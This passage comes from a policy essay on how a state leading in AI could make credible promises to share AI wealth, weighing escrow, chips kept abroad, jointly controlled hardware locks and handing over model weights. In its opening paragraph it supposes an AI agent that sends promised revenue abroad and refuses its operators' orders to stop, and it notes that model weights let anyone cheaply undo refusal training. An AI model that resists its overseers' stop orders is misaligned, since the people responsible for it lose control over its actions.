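The other objection is that AI might make promises easier to keep. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that autonomous AI agents could serve as commitment devices by carrying out actions under complex conditions. For example, an AI system that managed a company's revenue could automatically send the promised share abroad and refuse orders to stop. But Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo its training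 to refuse certain requests. Other countries would also find it hard to verify that the state had not secretly replaced the approved system. Until someone solves these problems, other countries can trust such a system only as much as they trust the government it is supposed to bind.

### What a state could put beyond its own control

If promises and penalties both fail, only assets that the state has already given up would be safe. Patell and Guest examine this possibility through escrow, under which the United States would lose its deposit if it broke a commitment. They consider a larger commitment than sharing wealth, a promise that the United States will not use AI to threaten other countries' survival, but most of the same difficulties apply to both.

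Holding a state's assets as security for a treaty promise has three main problems. If the assets are returned on a fixed date, the state can wait until then and break its promise the next day. The amount must also be large enough to matter to a state that AI has made far richer, and few governments would agree to that today. Finally, a state with overwhelming power might take the assets back by force.

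The most interesting proposal is to use computing power instead of money as collateral. A state could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so it would not have to wait for their return. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the state broke its word. Bostrom similarly suggests spreading an AI company's data centres over several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its promises. He also mentions a technical lock that would let a set number of parties jointly disable the hardware.

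Chips abroad would be much better security than the embassies and flats that award holders have pursued, because the state would need them to earn its AI income. But they would lose value quickly as newer chips appeared, so the state would have to keep sending replacements, as Iran had to keep refilling its security account. It could stop once it had enough computing power at home. The host country would also have to be willing to act against a much stronger state, even though the main victim might be someone else.

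A foreign fund's shares in a Delaware AI company would be legally located in Delaware, like the shares in Citgo's parent, so the United States could seize or cancel them without having to reach any assets abroad. Dividends that the fund had already received and invested outside the United States would be harder to reach. But cash would only partly protect the fund, because a sum that looks generous today could be trivial once AI has transformed the economy.

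Handing over the AI itself would be the most durable transfer. A country with its own copy of a model's weights and enough chips to run it could keep using the model after relations broke down, although the copy would gradually fall behind. But Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to highly capable systems could spread dangerous capabilities. A leading state would also hesitate to arm a rival.

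*Sharing the AI Windfall* observes that very large and irrevocable financial benefits start to look like sharing power. This seems right, and such arrangements are hard to obtain because a leading state would have to give up some of the advantage it hoped to gain from AI to make its promise believable. It is most likely to agree while it needs chips, capital or cooperation from others, or while it fears that another country might win. No government is known to have placed chips, money or equity in escrow to guarantee a share of AI wealth.
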